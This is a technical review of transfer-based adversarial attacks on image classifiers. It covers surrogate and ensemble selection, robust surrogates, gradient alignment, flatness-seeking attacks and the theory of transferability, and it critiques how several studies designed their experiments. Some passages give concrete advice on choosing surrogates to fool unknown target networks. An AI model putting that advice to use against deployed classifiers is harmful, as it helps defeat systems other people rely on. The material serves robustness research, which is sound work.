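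Even for the same named pair of architectures, success rates vary between studies. For OPS from ResNet-50 at the same budget, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports 65.0% on ViT-B and 67.2% on Swin-B, about 25 to 30 points below the benchmark. It counts only images that every model labelled correctly before the attack, which can explain only part of the difference. The rest must come from the trained weights, the network sizes or the attack settings. A success rate "from ResNet-50 to ViT" therefore applies to two particular trained networks and may be quite different for another pair with the same names.

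### The medical-imaging results

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report matrices of attack success for four convolutional networks and three transformers on medical images (tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal images and chest X-rays). They averaged success over seven attacks and five budgets. Among the convolutional networks, attacks succeeded least often against ResNet-50 (72.0% to 73.5%, depending on the surrogate) and most often against Inception-v3 (81.2% to 82.4%). Success rates for transformers varied little, with every pair between 91.1% and 93.4%. They conclude that transformers tend to develop more similar weaknesses than convolutional networks do.

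The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It covers transfer only within each family, not between the two. More seriously, the networks had learned ImageNet's categories and had no further training on the medical images. The study counts every image mislabelled after the attack as a success, but a network guessing at random among the nine tissue types would mislabel 89% of slides without any attack.

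Many of the errors seem to have been present before the attack. Raising the perturbation budget sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, increased average transfer between convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Six attacks, ranging from a single-step method to variance tuning, all had success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, although such attacks usually differ widely. Success on ResNet-50 also barely depended on which surrogate produced the images. If the attack had caused most of the errors, the budget, method and surrogate should each have mattered more. ResNet-50 may have made fewer mistakes before the attack.

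The ensemble attack stood out, with 92.3% success, but Curl and colleagues computed it on all the networks in a family, so the ensemble may have included the target. The result is weak evidence about architecture until someone repeats the work with networks trained on the medical tasks and excludes errors those networks made before the attack.

### Aligned gradients

The most direct explanation for transfer is that a change that raises the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. If g_S and g_T are the gradients of the two losses for the same image, their alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

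cos = (g_S · g_T) / (‖g_S‖ ‖g_T‖)

It is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the attacker moves the image a short distance r along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

r · ‖g_T‖ · cos

This explanation can still hold despite the near-perpendicular gradients that Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet, because the budget is much larger than a white-box attack needs. They could fool a network they had full access to with a root mean square deviation below 2, but those images transferred poorly, and transfer became common only at around 23. If a move of 2 along the target's own gradient is enough to fool it, and the alignment with the surrogate's gradient is 0.1, then by the approximation above, a move of 20 along the surrogate's gradient has the same effect.

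An alignment of 0.1 would be far above chance, even though it corresponds to a nearly perpendicular angle of 84 degrees, because two random directions in a space of 150,528 colour values typically have an alignment of only about 0.003. Small alignments can matter a great deal when the attack is allowed to make large changes to the image. The calculation is rough, because gradients change direction as the image changes.

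The size of the target's gradient can explain why transfer between two networks is asymmetric, because the formula includes gradient size for the target only. The target's confidence can also explain it, because a network with low confidence in the correct label needs a smaller rise in loss to change its prediction. Alignment at the original image cannot, because the cosine is the same in both directions. GoogLeNet may have been an easy target because of large gradients or low confidence, but the matrix alone does not show which.

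*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses a coarser measure of alignment. The researchers recorded whether the gradient for each colour value was positive, negative or too small to matter, and compared the results between networks. Similarity was consistently positive between robust networks, but close to zero between ordinary networks and between an ordinary network and a robust one. Transfer followed the same pattern under a plain iterated attack at 4/255.

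Stronger attacks don't depend on this kind of alignment. In the same study, OPS computed on an ordinary ConvNeXt-B at 16/255 succeeded against three other ordinary networks on an average of 95.5% of images, though their maps hardly resembled its own. An attack that takes many steps doesn't have to follow the target's gradient at the starting point, as long as it ends up across a boundary that both networks share. Liu and colleagues found that the boundaries between labels align well across networks even though the gradients do not.

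### Smoothness and size

A network's loss is smooth if its gradient changes slowly as the image changes. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the loss's sharpest curvature around an image. They derive an upper limit on the probability of transfer that depends on the smoothness of both networks and the alignment of their gradients. They argue that adversarial images computed on a smooth surrogate transfer less well to a target with a rougher loss.

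To test this, they trained target ResNets with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.4 and attacked them with CWA at 8/255, using an ensemble of ten surrogates. A low learning rate, which means smaller weight adjustments at each training step, tends to produce rougher networks. Lower learning rates improved resistance to transfer by up to 64%, while higher ones improved resistance by up to 28% against an attack that queries the target. The architecture stayed the same, so a routine training choice can change transfer considerably.

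Smoothness may not fully explain the difference. All ten surrogates were trained with the default settings, including a learning rate of 0.1. Lowering the target's learning rate therefore made the target rougher, but also made its training less like that of the surrogates. Also training the surrogates at low rates could separate the two effects. If roughness itself protects the target, the protection should remain.

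Smoothness also doesn't explain why transformers are hard targets for convolutional surrogates. *BlackboxBench* found that ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T have smoother boundaries between labels than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and that they resist query-based attacks better. By Zimmer and Karame's argument, the smoother transformer should be more vulnerable to transferred attacks, but the momentum attack from ResNet-50 fooled ViT less often than any other target. The two studies measure smoothness differently, but the mismatch suggests that something else matters more for transfer between these families.

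The size of the surrogate may also explain why success differs. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) used ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and VGG-16 as surrogates to compute seven existing attacks and a new one that changes a compressed version of the image. The table gives success rates on ViT-B/16 in per cent.

| Surrogate | Average of seven existing attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
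| VGG-16 | 25.8 | 93.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.2 | 71.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 49.2 | 81.7 |

The deeper ResNet was a better surrogate than the shallower one with all eight attacks. ResNet-152 was also slightly better than ResNet-50 in the 2016 matrix. Depth therefore seems to help within the ResNet family, perhaps because the deeper network learns more of what other accurate networks learn.

No simple rule about model complexity explains the results for VGG-16, which was the worst of the three surrogates on average for the existing attacks but by far the best for the new one. Shaar and colleagues suggest that its simpler, more generic features suit their method. A ranking of surrogates made with one attack can reverse with another, so an attacker who relies on a ranking from a different attack may choose a poor surrogate.

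### Patches, attention and fine detail

An attack on a convolutional network could depend on fine local texture that a transformer, which combines patches from the whole image, hardly uses. Shaar and colleagues argue similarly that pixel gradients exploit rapidly varying patterns specific to one architecture, and that gradual changes in colour and brightness transfer better.

One attack uses the encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to compress the image to a small set of numbers. The attacker changes those numbers for 150 steps to raise the surrogate's loss, and the decoder turns them back into an image. Small changes to the compressed version mostly become smooth changes in the picture. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the method averaged 86.5% success on four transformers, compared with 72.8% for the best existing attack.

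The comparison isn't entirely even. The method penalises changes beyond 16/255 but does not clip them, so some colour values can exceed the limit that applies to most of the other attacks. The encoder and decoder also alter an image slightly even without an attack. Some of the method's advantage may come from these extra changes.

Blurring the gradient before each step, as Dong's team proposed in 2019, is a simpler way to make the changes smoother, but it did not improve transfer to transformers. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, blurring lowered the success rate of attacks made on ResNet-50 from 28.1% to 19.0% on Swin and from 22.5% to 16.5% on PiT, and left the rate on ViT almost unchanged. It did help against two purification defences. Smoothness alone is evidently not enough for an attack to transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer. Changes that follow the structure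 of natural images may help, but these experiments do not isolate that effect.

Moving parts of the image around works much better. Block Shuffle and Rotation cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them before each gradient calculation, so the perturbation has to work even when parts of the image are in unfamiliar places. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised success on ViT from 14.5% to 54.3% and on Swin from 28.1% to 84.7%. Success on VGG-16 also rose, from 57.9% to 96.8%. VGG-16 doesn't divide images into blocks as transformers do, so the method probably reduces overfitting to the surrogate in general.

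Attacks computed on transformers also give indirect evidence. One omits the part of the gradient that passes through attention and perturbs a random selection of patches. Computed on ViT, it succeeded against convolutional networks on 47% to 69% of images. This is consistent with the idea that gradients through attention are too specific to the surrogate, but without a plain attack on the same ViT, the improvement in transfer cannot be measured.

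Among the transformers, ViT resisted the momentum attack from ResNet-50 best and Swin least. Swin limits attention to small windows and merges patches from stage to stage, which makes it more like a convolutional network than ViT is. The result fits the architectural explanation, but the networks also differ in size and training. To show that patches or attention cause the gap, an experiment would have to change only those parts and keep the training the same.

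### The same architecture with different training

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) keeps the architecture the same and changes the training. The researchers attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust one, each with images computed on the other, using a plain iterated attack with a budget of 4/255.

A shared architecture does not appear to be enough for attacks to transfer. The ordinary and robust networks have the same architecture, but images from the ordinary network fooled the robust one in only 0.4% of cases (two out of 500), and images from the robust network fooled the ordinary one in 5.6%. Six more elaborate attacks did little better, reaching at most 2.2% and 6.4%, respectively.

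Robust networks of other architectures were much better surrogates for the robust ResNet-50:

| Surrogate | Success on the robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| The same robust ResNet-50 (white-box) | 32.2% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.4% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% |
| Robust ViT-B | 7.4% |
| Robust Swin-B | 7.0% |

The rates look low because even an attacker with full access succeeded on less than a third of the images. The robust surrogates reached more than a fifth of that rate, and the ordinary ResNet-50 reached about an eightieth. Matching this target's training helped far more than matching its architecture. A robust transformer even did slightly better than a robust convolutional network.

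The experiment does not show that architecture is unimportant when the training is the same. Showing that would require comparing transfer between two separately trained ordinary ResNet-50s with transfer between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an ordinary transformer, but the study has only one ordinary and one robust network of each architecture. Plain attacks also transferred poorly everywhere at this budget. Images from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary architectures in only 1.4% to 3.6% of cases.

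In the same study, plain iterated attacks at 16/255 computed on a robust Swin-B succeeded on an average of 78.5% of images against ordinary networks, compared with 6.2% for attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. The two surrogates differ in both architecture and training, so this comparison cannot show which caused the difference. The higher average also includes an ordinary Swin-B, which shares the robust surrogate's architecture and misclassified 95.6% of the attacked images. On ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, the two targets whose architecture matches neither surrogate, attacks from the robust Swin-B still averaged about 70%, compared with 6% for those from the ResNet-50. A fair estimate of the effect of robust training would also need attacks computed on an ordinary Swin-B.

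### Robust networks as surrogates

The December 2025 study by Awad and colleagues includes the missing comparison, with an ordinary and a robust version of each of its four surrogate architectures. The table gives the average accuracy after the attack, with the fall relative to clean-image accuracy in brackets.

| Surrogate | Ordinary targets (78.3% before) | Robust targets (64.3% before) |
|---|---|---|
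| Ordinary | 32.9% (58%) | 48.1% (25%) |
| Robust | 26.6% (66%) | 13.2% (80%) |

Robust surrogates had a modest advantage against ordinary networks and a very large one against robust networks. Awad and colleagues emphasise that robust networks are most vulnerable to one another. They compare the accuracy that remains after an attack, which exaggerates this vulnerability because the robust targets started 14 points lower. Robust surrogates lowered accuracy by about the same amount on both kinds of target, 51 and 52 percentage points.

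On ordinary targets, robust training of the surrogates helped most when attacks transferred from convolutional networks to the transformer. Attacks built on ordinary convolutional surrogates left ViT-Base with 52.4% accuracy, and those built on robust ones left it with 34.7%. Between convolutional networks, robust surrogates reduced target accuracy only from 27.3% to 22.2%.

Ordinary surrogates sometimes worked better than robust ones when the surrogate and target were closely related. Attacks from DenseNet-121 on DenseNet-201 left the target with 8.5% accuracy when the surrogate was ordinary and 12.0% when it was robust. From ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base, the figures were 33.9% and 39.5%. Two ordinary networks from one family probably rely on the same fine details, which a robust surrogate has learned to ignore.

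The "robust" networks in these experiments differ widely in robustness. Awad and colleagues trained theirs against changes of only 2/255 and then attacked them with changes of 16/255, so it is not surprising that a suitable attack succeeded. The robust networks in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* resisted better, with plain attacks between them at 16/255 succeeding on an average of 37.2% of images. Both studies found the same ordering of surrogates for robust targets, but their results give no reason to expect every robust network to lose four fifths of its accuracy.

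### Features that networks share

These results bear on an influential explanation of transfer, which is that different networks learn the same non-robust features. A non-robust feature is a pattern, such as a faint texture common in photographs of cats, that helps predict the correct label but means nothing to people and changes under a tiny alteration to the image. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves its predictions, so two networks trained on the same photographs may learn the same fragile patterns. An attack that alters those patterns would then mislead both. This would also explain why networks often give the same wrong label, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed in 2014.

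Adversarial training discourages models from using such features, because they fail on the altered training images. If shared non-robust features cause transfer, an attack from an ordinary surrogate should work on ordinary targets and mostly fail on robust ones. A robust surrogate forces the attacker to alter more meaningful features, such as the shape of an animal's head. Ordinary and robust targets both use these features, so the attack should work on both. All four predictions match the averages in Awad and colleagues' experiment.

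Awad and colleagues also examined which parts of an image their networks relied on. For a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 responded mainly to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version responded to feather texture and patches of background. The pictures illustrate the explanation well, but a few examples can't establish that this difference caused the transfer across 16 targets. Adversarial training changes both a network's gradients and its smoothness, and either could contribute.

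Researchers also disagree about how widely networks share non-robust features. Shaar and colleagues describe these features as specific to an architecture and blame them for poor transfer to transformers. The shared-feature explanation holds only if many networks have at least some of them in common. Both views could be right if closely related networks share many non-robust features and distantly related ones share few. That would fit the strong transfer between ordinary DenseNets and the weaker transfer from ordinary convolutional networks to ViT-Base.

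*BlackboxBench* found that adversarial examples transfer better between networks trained with the same strategy, and attributes this to the networks' reliance on the same image frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail. On that account, training influences which patterns a network uses, and architecture affects which of them it can learn easily. This makes the effects of training and architecture hard to separate, especially when comparing transformers with older convolutional networks, because the two are often trained differently.

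### Choosing the members of an ensemble

If the attacker knows the target's architecture and training, the best surrogate is usually a model with a closely related architecture and the same kind of training. TransferBench likewise found high success when surrogates resembled the target. An attacker without that knowledge needs surrogates that produce attacks that work on many kinds of network.

In Awad and colleagues' full results, the best single surrogate across all 16 targets was the robust EfficientNet-B0, which left them with 14% accuracy on average and never more than 39%. It was the best of the eight surrogates on ten targets. It even beat the ordinary ViT-Tiny at attacking the ordinary ViT-Base, leaving 29.7% accuracy instead of 33.9%. A robust convolutional network is therefore a sensible first choice of surrogate at a budget of 16/255.

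The targets on which the attack did less well suggest what to add to the ensemble. The attack left 16.8% on the robust ViT-Base, compared with 6.9% on the robust ViT-Tiny, and 22.9% on the ordinary EfficientNet-B7, compared with 14.4% on the ordinary EfficientNet-B0. An attacker building an ensemble of four could reasonably use an ordinary and a robust network from each family. A second or third ordinary ResNet would probably add less, though it may be worthwhile against a ResNet target.

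This advice is based on attacks that use one surrogate at a time. Attacks from two surrogates may each do well alone but succeed on the same images, in which case adding the second surrogate helps little. A weaker surrogate may be more useful if its attacks succeed on images where the others fail. Researchers could check this by recording which images each surrogate's attacks succeed on, as well as how many, and by adding networks one at a time to the same ensemble.

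The perturbation budget also affects success. At 4/255, attacks on a robust surrogate often fail on the surrogate itself, even with full access to it. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacks at that budget fooled the robust ResNet-50 in only 32.2% of cases, and images computed on it rarely fooled the ordinary version. When the budget is small and the target is ordinary, an ordinary surrogate with a stronger attack may be the better choice. At 4/255, OPS from the ordinary ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 14.3% on three other ordinary architectures, compared with 2.8% for the plain attack.

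Finally, robust members need a combining rule that preserves their influence. The same study found that the gradients of robust networks are much more concentrated around zero than those of ordinary networks, so ordinary networks can dominate a plain average. This may partly explain why two robust surrogates helped the equal-weight attack so little in the CWA experiments.

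## What theory explains about attacking several models

Experiments show that using more surrogates usually improves transfer, but not why, or how far the improvement extends to a classifier unlike any of the surrogates. Most theories start by comparing an attack to machine learning. Training adjusts a network's parameters to fit a set of photographs, and the network then has to work on new photographs. An attack similarly adjusts an image's colour values to fool a set of surrogates, and the image then has to fool a new model.

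| Training a classifier | Attacking with an ensemble |
|---|---|
| Training photographs | Surrogate models |
| Trained parameters | Colour values of the altered image |
| Test photographs | Unseen target model |
| Good results on the training photographs only | Success on the surrogates only |

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the analogy to the 2017 momentum paper by Dong and colleagues. Many later attacks also borrow from training. For example, randomly resizing the image at each step copies the practice of training on altered versions of each photograph.

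The analogy between attacking surrogate models and training on photographs is weakest for the target model. Developers usually draw training and test photographs from the same source, so the training set is representative of the test set. Attackers use whichever surrogates they can get, and the target may be a very different model.

### Average loss and transferability error

For an untargeted attack on T surrogates f₁ to f_T, the average loss on the surrogates is

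L_S(x′) = (1/T) Σₖ L(fₖ(x′), y)

This is the quantity that loss fusion raises. The attacker would prefer to raise the average over all the models that the target might be:

L_P(x′) = E_f [L(f(x′), y)]

E_f stands for the average over a probability distribution of models. Nobody can compute it, because it covers models the attacker does not have.

Let x* be the image within the budget that has the highest L_P. Yao and colleagues define the transferability error of an image x′ as its shortfall from that best image:

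TE(x′) = L_P(x*) − L_P(x′)

The transferability error is provably at most twice the largest gap, on any allowed image, between L_S, the average loss on the surrogates, and L_P, the average loss over all models. Suppose the gap never exceeds 0.3 and x*, the allowed image with the highest L_P, has an L_P of 3.0. Its L_S is then at least 2.7. The attacker's image has the highest L_S of any allowed image, so its L_S is also at least 2.7, and its L_P is at least 2.4. The transferability error is therefore at most 0.6.

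The argument holds only if the attacker finds the image with the highest surrogate loss. A few gradient steps may not find it, especially when the ensemble is large and its gradients mostly cancel.

An attack can also fail when its transferability error is small. If the budget is close to zero, nearly every attack fails, but the error is tiny because every allowed image is about as good as the best one. The same can happen when the models are very robust.

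### Vulnerability and diversity

Yao and colleagues split the average loss into two parts, following a standard result in statistics. Take a task with two categories, labelled 1 and −1, and let the loss be the squared difference between a model's prediction and the true label. If f̄ is the average prediction, each model's error is

fₖ − y = (fₖ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring gives the squares of the two brackets plus twice their product. The deviations fₖ − f̄ add up to zero, so the product disappears from the average over the models:

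average loss = (f̄ − y)² + (1/T) Σₖ (fₖ − f̄)²

Yao and colleagues call the first term vulnerability and the second diversity. Vulnerability is the loss of the average prediction, and diversity is the variance of the predictions. For a true label of 1 and three models:

| Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| −0.4 | 1.96 | 0.09 |
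| −0.1 | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Average: −0.1 | 1.27 | 0.06 |

The average prediction of −0.1 has a squared error of 1.21, and 1.21 + 0.06 = 1.27. The same split holds for the average over all models, so the transferability error equals L_P(x*) minus vulnerability minus diversity. Yao and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose surrogates that are strong and diverse.

That advice does not follow from the split. In the formula for the transferability error, diversity is the variance among all possible models. The attacker can influence this variance only through the image, so choosing different surrogates does not change it directly. The surrogates' own diversity appears only in the formula for L_S, and a high L_S helps the attacker only if it carries over to the target.

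An attack with a higher average loss can also fool fewer models. If a model's label is the sign of its prediction, the attack in the table fools two of the three models, because the third predicts 0.2, which still gives the correct label. If all three predicted −0.1, diversity would be zero and the loss would fall to 1.21, but the attack would fool all three. Diversity can help when an attack fails on average, since it may still fool a few models. When predictions are limited to between −1 and 1, the highest possible loss is 4, which occurs only when every model predicts −1 and diversity is zero.

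Yao and colleagues prove a similar split for many categories. There the consensus prediction is the geometric mean of the models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, which is the same as applying softmax to the average logits. Its loss is therefore the logit-fusion loss, and the split becomes

loss-fusion loss = logit-fusion loss + average disagreement with the consensus

The disagreement term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the loss was 2.36 with loss fusion and 1.46 with logit fusion, and the difference of 0.9 is the disagreement term. In an untargeted attack, loss fusion therefore favors images that make the surrogates disagree, while logit fusion does not. Logit fusion did better in Dong and colleagues' untargeted tests in 2017, which is some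 evidence that disagreement is not worth pursuing for its own sake.

### The test with 54 small networks

To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 surrogates on each of several datasets of small images. They used six designs, three fully connected and three convolutional, each with one to three layers before the final classifier. They trained each design with three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. The target was a separately trained ResNet-18, a much deeper network.

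The first experiment used a momentum attack with 20 steps. Success and loss rose steadily on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The variance of the predictions was about a tenth of the loss and had no consistent trend. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10, it kept rising for fully connected surrogates, but for convolutional surrogates it fell under weak weight decay and rose under stronger decay.

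In the second experiment, attack success rose as the ensemble grew to as many as 18 models. On CIFAR-10, diversity was about a hundredth as large as vulnerability and sometimes fell as the ensemble grew.

The split is an algebraic identity that holds for any set of predictions. No experiment could contradict it, so these results are not evidence for it, although Yao and colleagues read them that way. Whether diversity makes attacks succeed is still open, but the results suggest it doesn't, because vulnerability made up nearly all of the loss and success could rise while diversity fell. Varied surrogates may still help by steering the attack towards an image that works on more models, but that benefit would appear as higher vulnerability.

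The theory also offers a way to reconcile two groups of methods that seem to treat diversity in opposite ways. Ghost Networks and MBA create more varied surrogates, while SVRE and AdaEA reduce the differences between the surrogates' gradients. Yao and colleagues suggest that the first group raises diversity and the second raises vulnerability. A simpler explanation is that the methods do not conflict because Ghost Networks and MBA change which models the attacker uses, while SVRE and AdaEA change how the attacker combines them.

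### An upper bound on the error

The main theorem limits the transferability error using the number of surrogates, their complexity and their dependence on one another. If the surrogates are independent and no loss exceeds β, then with probability at least 1 − δ

TE(x′) ≤ 4R_T + √( (36β²/T) · ln(4√2/δ) )

R_T is a version of Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how easily a learner can fit noise. To define it, give each surrogate a plus or a minus at random. Then look for an allowed image with high loss on the plus models and low loss on the minus models. If such an image exists for almost every assignment, images are flexible enough to fit the quirks of any particular ensemble, and R_T is large. For fully connected networks with l layers, Yao and colleagues show that

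R_T ≤ (√(2l · ln 2) + 1) · B · W / √T

B limits the size of the image, and W is the product of every layer's largest weight norm. Both parts of the bound shrink as 1/√T, so using four times as many surrogates halves the bound.

The bound is far too loose to predict the result of a real attack. For 95% confidence and a maximum loss of 1, the second term alone is 6.5 with four surrogates and 1.6 with 64. The transferability error cannot exceed the maximum loss, so a bound above 1 rules out nothing. The second term drops below 1 only at 171 surrogates and reaches 0.1 at about 17,000. The complexity term can be much larger, because it multiplies the norms of all the layers. With sixteen layers that each have a norm of 5, W is about 150 billion.

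The bound is loose, but it agrees with the experiments on the number of surrogates. The evidence on surrogate complexity is mixed. When Yao and colleagues capped the weight norms of small surrogates at 0.1, the attack left an average accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 77.9% for a cap of 1.0 and 80.5% for a cap of 5.0. The simplest surrogates therefore gave the weakest attack. The bound does not capture this because it limits only the gap to the best possible image, and surrogates that are too simple learn little that other networks share.

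They also fine-tuned VGG-16, Inception-v3 and Visformer on ImageNet with a loss that reduced the size of the weights. Images from a momentum attack on the three then fooled five unseen networks 61.9% of the time on average, up from 60.1% before fine-tuning. A gain of under 2 points is weak support, especially without a comparison to the same networks given extra training with the ordinary loss.

When the surrogates depend on one another, the bound has an additional factor, a Hellinger integral, which compares the joint distribution of the surrogates' parameters with what it would be if they were independent. This factor equals 1 for independent surrogates and grows with their dependence. In a simplified example, Yao and colleagues treat some of the surrogates as fixed and the rest as random. The second term still shrinks to zero if the number of fixed surrogates grows more slowly than the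 ensemble, but it levels off above zero if the fixed surrogates remain a constant share of the ensemble.

The theory describes less dependence between surrogates as more diversity, but this differs from the diversity term in its decomposition. For example, a surrogate trained to disagree with another depends heavily on it, yet their predictions differ greatly. Two networks trained independently may also give almost identical predictions.

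### When the target comes from a different population

Independence may be the easier requirement to meet. An attacker who trains one architecture on the same data from several random starting points gets independent draws from the networks this procedure can produce. The average over those draws describes other networks of the same kind but may be a poor guide to a transformer or a robust model.

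Yao and colleagues extend their theorem by treating the surrogates and the target as draws from a distribution of all classifiers with low error. This assumption is broader but no easier to satisfy, because a few popular public networks are not a random sample of accurate classifiers.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, address the problem directly. They give the example of a ResNet-50 surrogate and a ViT target, which may share training data but differ so much in architecture and training that ordinary learning theory can mislead. They measure an attack's failure, so lower values are better for the attacker, and limit failure on the target by the sum of

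- failure on the surrogates,
- the sharpness of that failure around the image,
- the discrepancy between the surrogate and target populations,
- a constant that depends on how well the attack must do on the surrogates,
- a confidence term that shrinks with more surrogates.

In the simplest version, the discrepancy is the largest difference between the attack's average failure on the surrogates and on the targets, over all images that fool the surrogates well enough. The bound then nearly restates the problem, since failure on the targets cannot exceed failure on the surrogates by more than the largest possible difference. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker without access to the targets cannot calculate the discrepancy. They use it as a reason to choose varied surrogates, in the hope that some resemble the targets.

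The confidence term is also large because it depends on the number of colour values in the image. If the neighbourhood used to measure sharpness has a radius equal to the perturbation budget, the term is about 20 for 64 surrogates and a 224-by-224 image, while failure cannot exceed 1. A wider neighbourhood shrinks the term, but the attack must then keep working under larger changes to the image.

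### How fast the image approaches the best one

The scaling-law study by Liu and colleagues includes two theorems on what happens as the number of surrogates T grows without limit. The attack is targeted, so a lower loss is better. Let x̂ be the image with the lowest average loss on the surrogates and x* the one with the lowest average loss over all models. The first theorem gives

√T · (x̂ − x*) → N(0, H⁻¹CH⁻¹)

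N denotes a normal distribution centred on zero. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at x*, and C is the covariance of the surrogates' gradients at x*, which describes how much the gradients vary between surrogates.

The distance between the two images therefore shrinks as 1/√T. The excess loss, L_P(x̂) − L_P(x*), shrinks as 1/T, because the loss rises with the square of the distance from its minimum. Going from four surrogates to 16 halves the distance and cuts the excess loss to a quarter.

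The proof sets the gradient of the average loss to zero at both x̂ and x*, which is correct at an unconstrained minimum. But an attack has a budget, and its best image usually has many colour values at the limit, where a larger change would reduce the loss further. Suppose raising a red value always lowers the average loss, and the limit is 16. The best change is then exactly 16, and the gradient there isn't zero. If raising the value also always lowers the surrogates' average loss, x̂ has the same red value and the error in it is zero, rather than shrinking gradually as 1/√T. The budget can therefore help the attacker, but the theorem does not describe that case.

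The theorem also assumes that x̂ approaches x*, but neural networks have many local minima, and a 40-step attack may end in a poor one. The theorem's formula requires H to be invertible, which it is not if the curvature is zero in some direction of change to the image.

The most important assumption is that the attacker draws the surrogates independently from the same distribution that defines L_P. Liu and colleagues use public ImageNet networks, which do not strictly meet this assumption, so they describe the theorems as a sign of convergence that is not directly related to their measurements.

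The second theorem replaces C with H for the cross-entropy loss, which simplifies the result to N(0, H⁻¹). Liu and colleagues state that the two matrices are equal but give no proof. In statistics, the corresponding matrices are equal when the data come from the model being fitted and the derivatives are with respect to its parameters. That result doesn't apply here because the label is fixed, the models vary, and the derivatives are with respect to the image. The equality can fail. If all the surrogates were identical, for example, their gradients would not vary and C would be zero, whatever the curvature H.

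The formula also does not describe ensembles of the size that anyone uses. With C equal to H, it gives an average excess loss of D/(2T), where D is the number of colour values and T is the number of surrogates. For D = 150,528 and 64 surrogates, that is 1,176, while the losses in the study usually lie between 0 and 10. Reducing the excess loss to 1 would take about 75,000 surrogates.

The theorems do not predict the measured scaling curve either. If excess loss falls as 1/T, where T is the number of surrogates, going from one surrogate to two removes half of it, while going from 32 to 64 removes only 1/64 of the original amount. The measured success rate rose by about the same number of points with each doubling. Both patterns could be true because they concern different quantities, but the study does not derive one from the other.

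### The dispute over flatness

A flat region is one where the loss changes little when the image changes slightly. Seeking such regions may help because the target's loss may look like a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's. An image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss could then miss the target's peak, while one on a broad plateau would still have high loss on both models. The idea comes from research on training, where networks whose parameters lie in flat regions often do better on new data.

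Attacks based on flatness came before any solid theory of why they work. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), whose attack penalises large gradients, acknowledges the lack of theoretical analysis. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced that concept, acknowledges a similar gap.

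Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, challenge the belief that flatter images necessarily transfer better. They study how much the loss changes when the attacker moves from the surrogate to the target, and derive an upper limit on the average square of that change. The limit has three parts:

- the difference between the two models' losses and gradients on the original image,
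- the size of the surrogate's gradient at the altered image,
- the surrogate's curvature there.

Flatness reduces the second and third parts, but it doesn't change the first or keep the loss high. For example, an ordinary photograph that a network labels confidently can lie in a very flat region without misleading any classifier. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) likewise treats flatness and high loss as separate goals that an attack has to balance.

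The theorem applies only when the squared length of the change to the image is small. At a budget of 16/255, the squared length can reach 593 for a 224-by-224 image with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. Fan and colleagues also argue that the first part is usually modest because both models do well on ordinary images, and that a surrogate therefore only needs to agree with the target on those images. Results for the ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 contradict that conclusion, since the two models agreed on all the original images but attacks from the ordinary one almost never fooled the robust one.

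Some flat regions may also be misleading. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes small flat areas surrounded by steep ones, which it calls deceptive flatness. The researchers suggest that saturation of the loss function can cause them. A targeted attack with cross-entropy can reach such an area once the surrogate gives the target class a high probability, whether or not any other model does. To avoid these areas, the researchers consider both the differences in loss and the size of the gradient around the image.

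The experimental case for flatness is stronger than the theoretical one. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (Long, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table gives their average success rates (%) on five unseen networks, three convolutional and two transformers.

| Attack | From Inception-v3 | From ViT-B |
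|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 31.2 | 41.3 |
| Variance tuning | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Resisting the worst nearby change | 53.8 | 58.3 |
| Penalising large gradients | 64.1 | 62.9 |
| Penalising curvature (their method) | 69.7 | 67.8 |

The last three attacks seek flat regions, and all three beat the others. Computation accounts for some of the difference, since the new method calculates 60 gradients per step and plain momentum calculates one. Variance tuning also needs many extra gradients and does much worse, so the extra gradients probably don't explain the whole difference. But seeking flatness does not guarantee an improvement, as CWA's poor results in the 2026 benchmark show.

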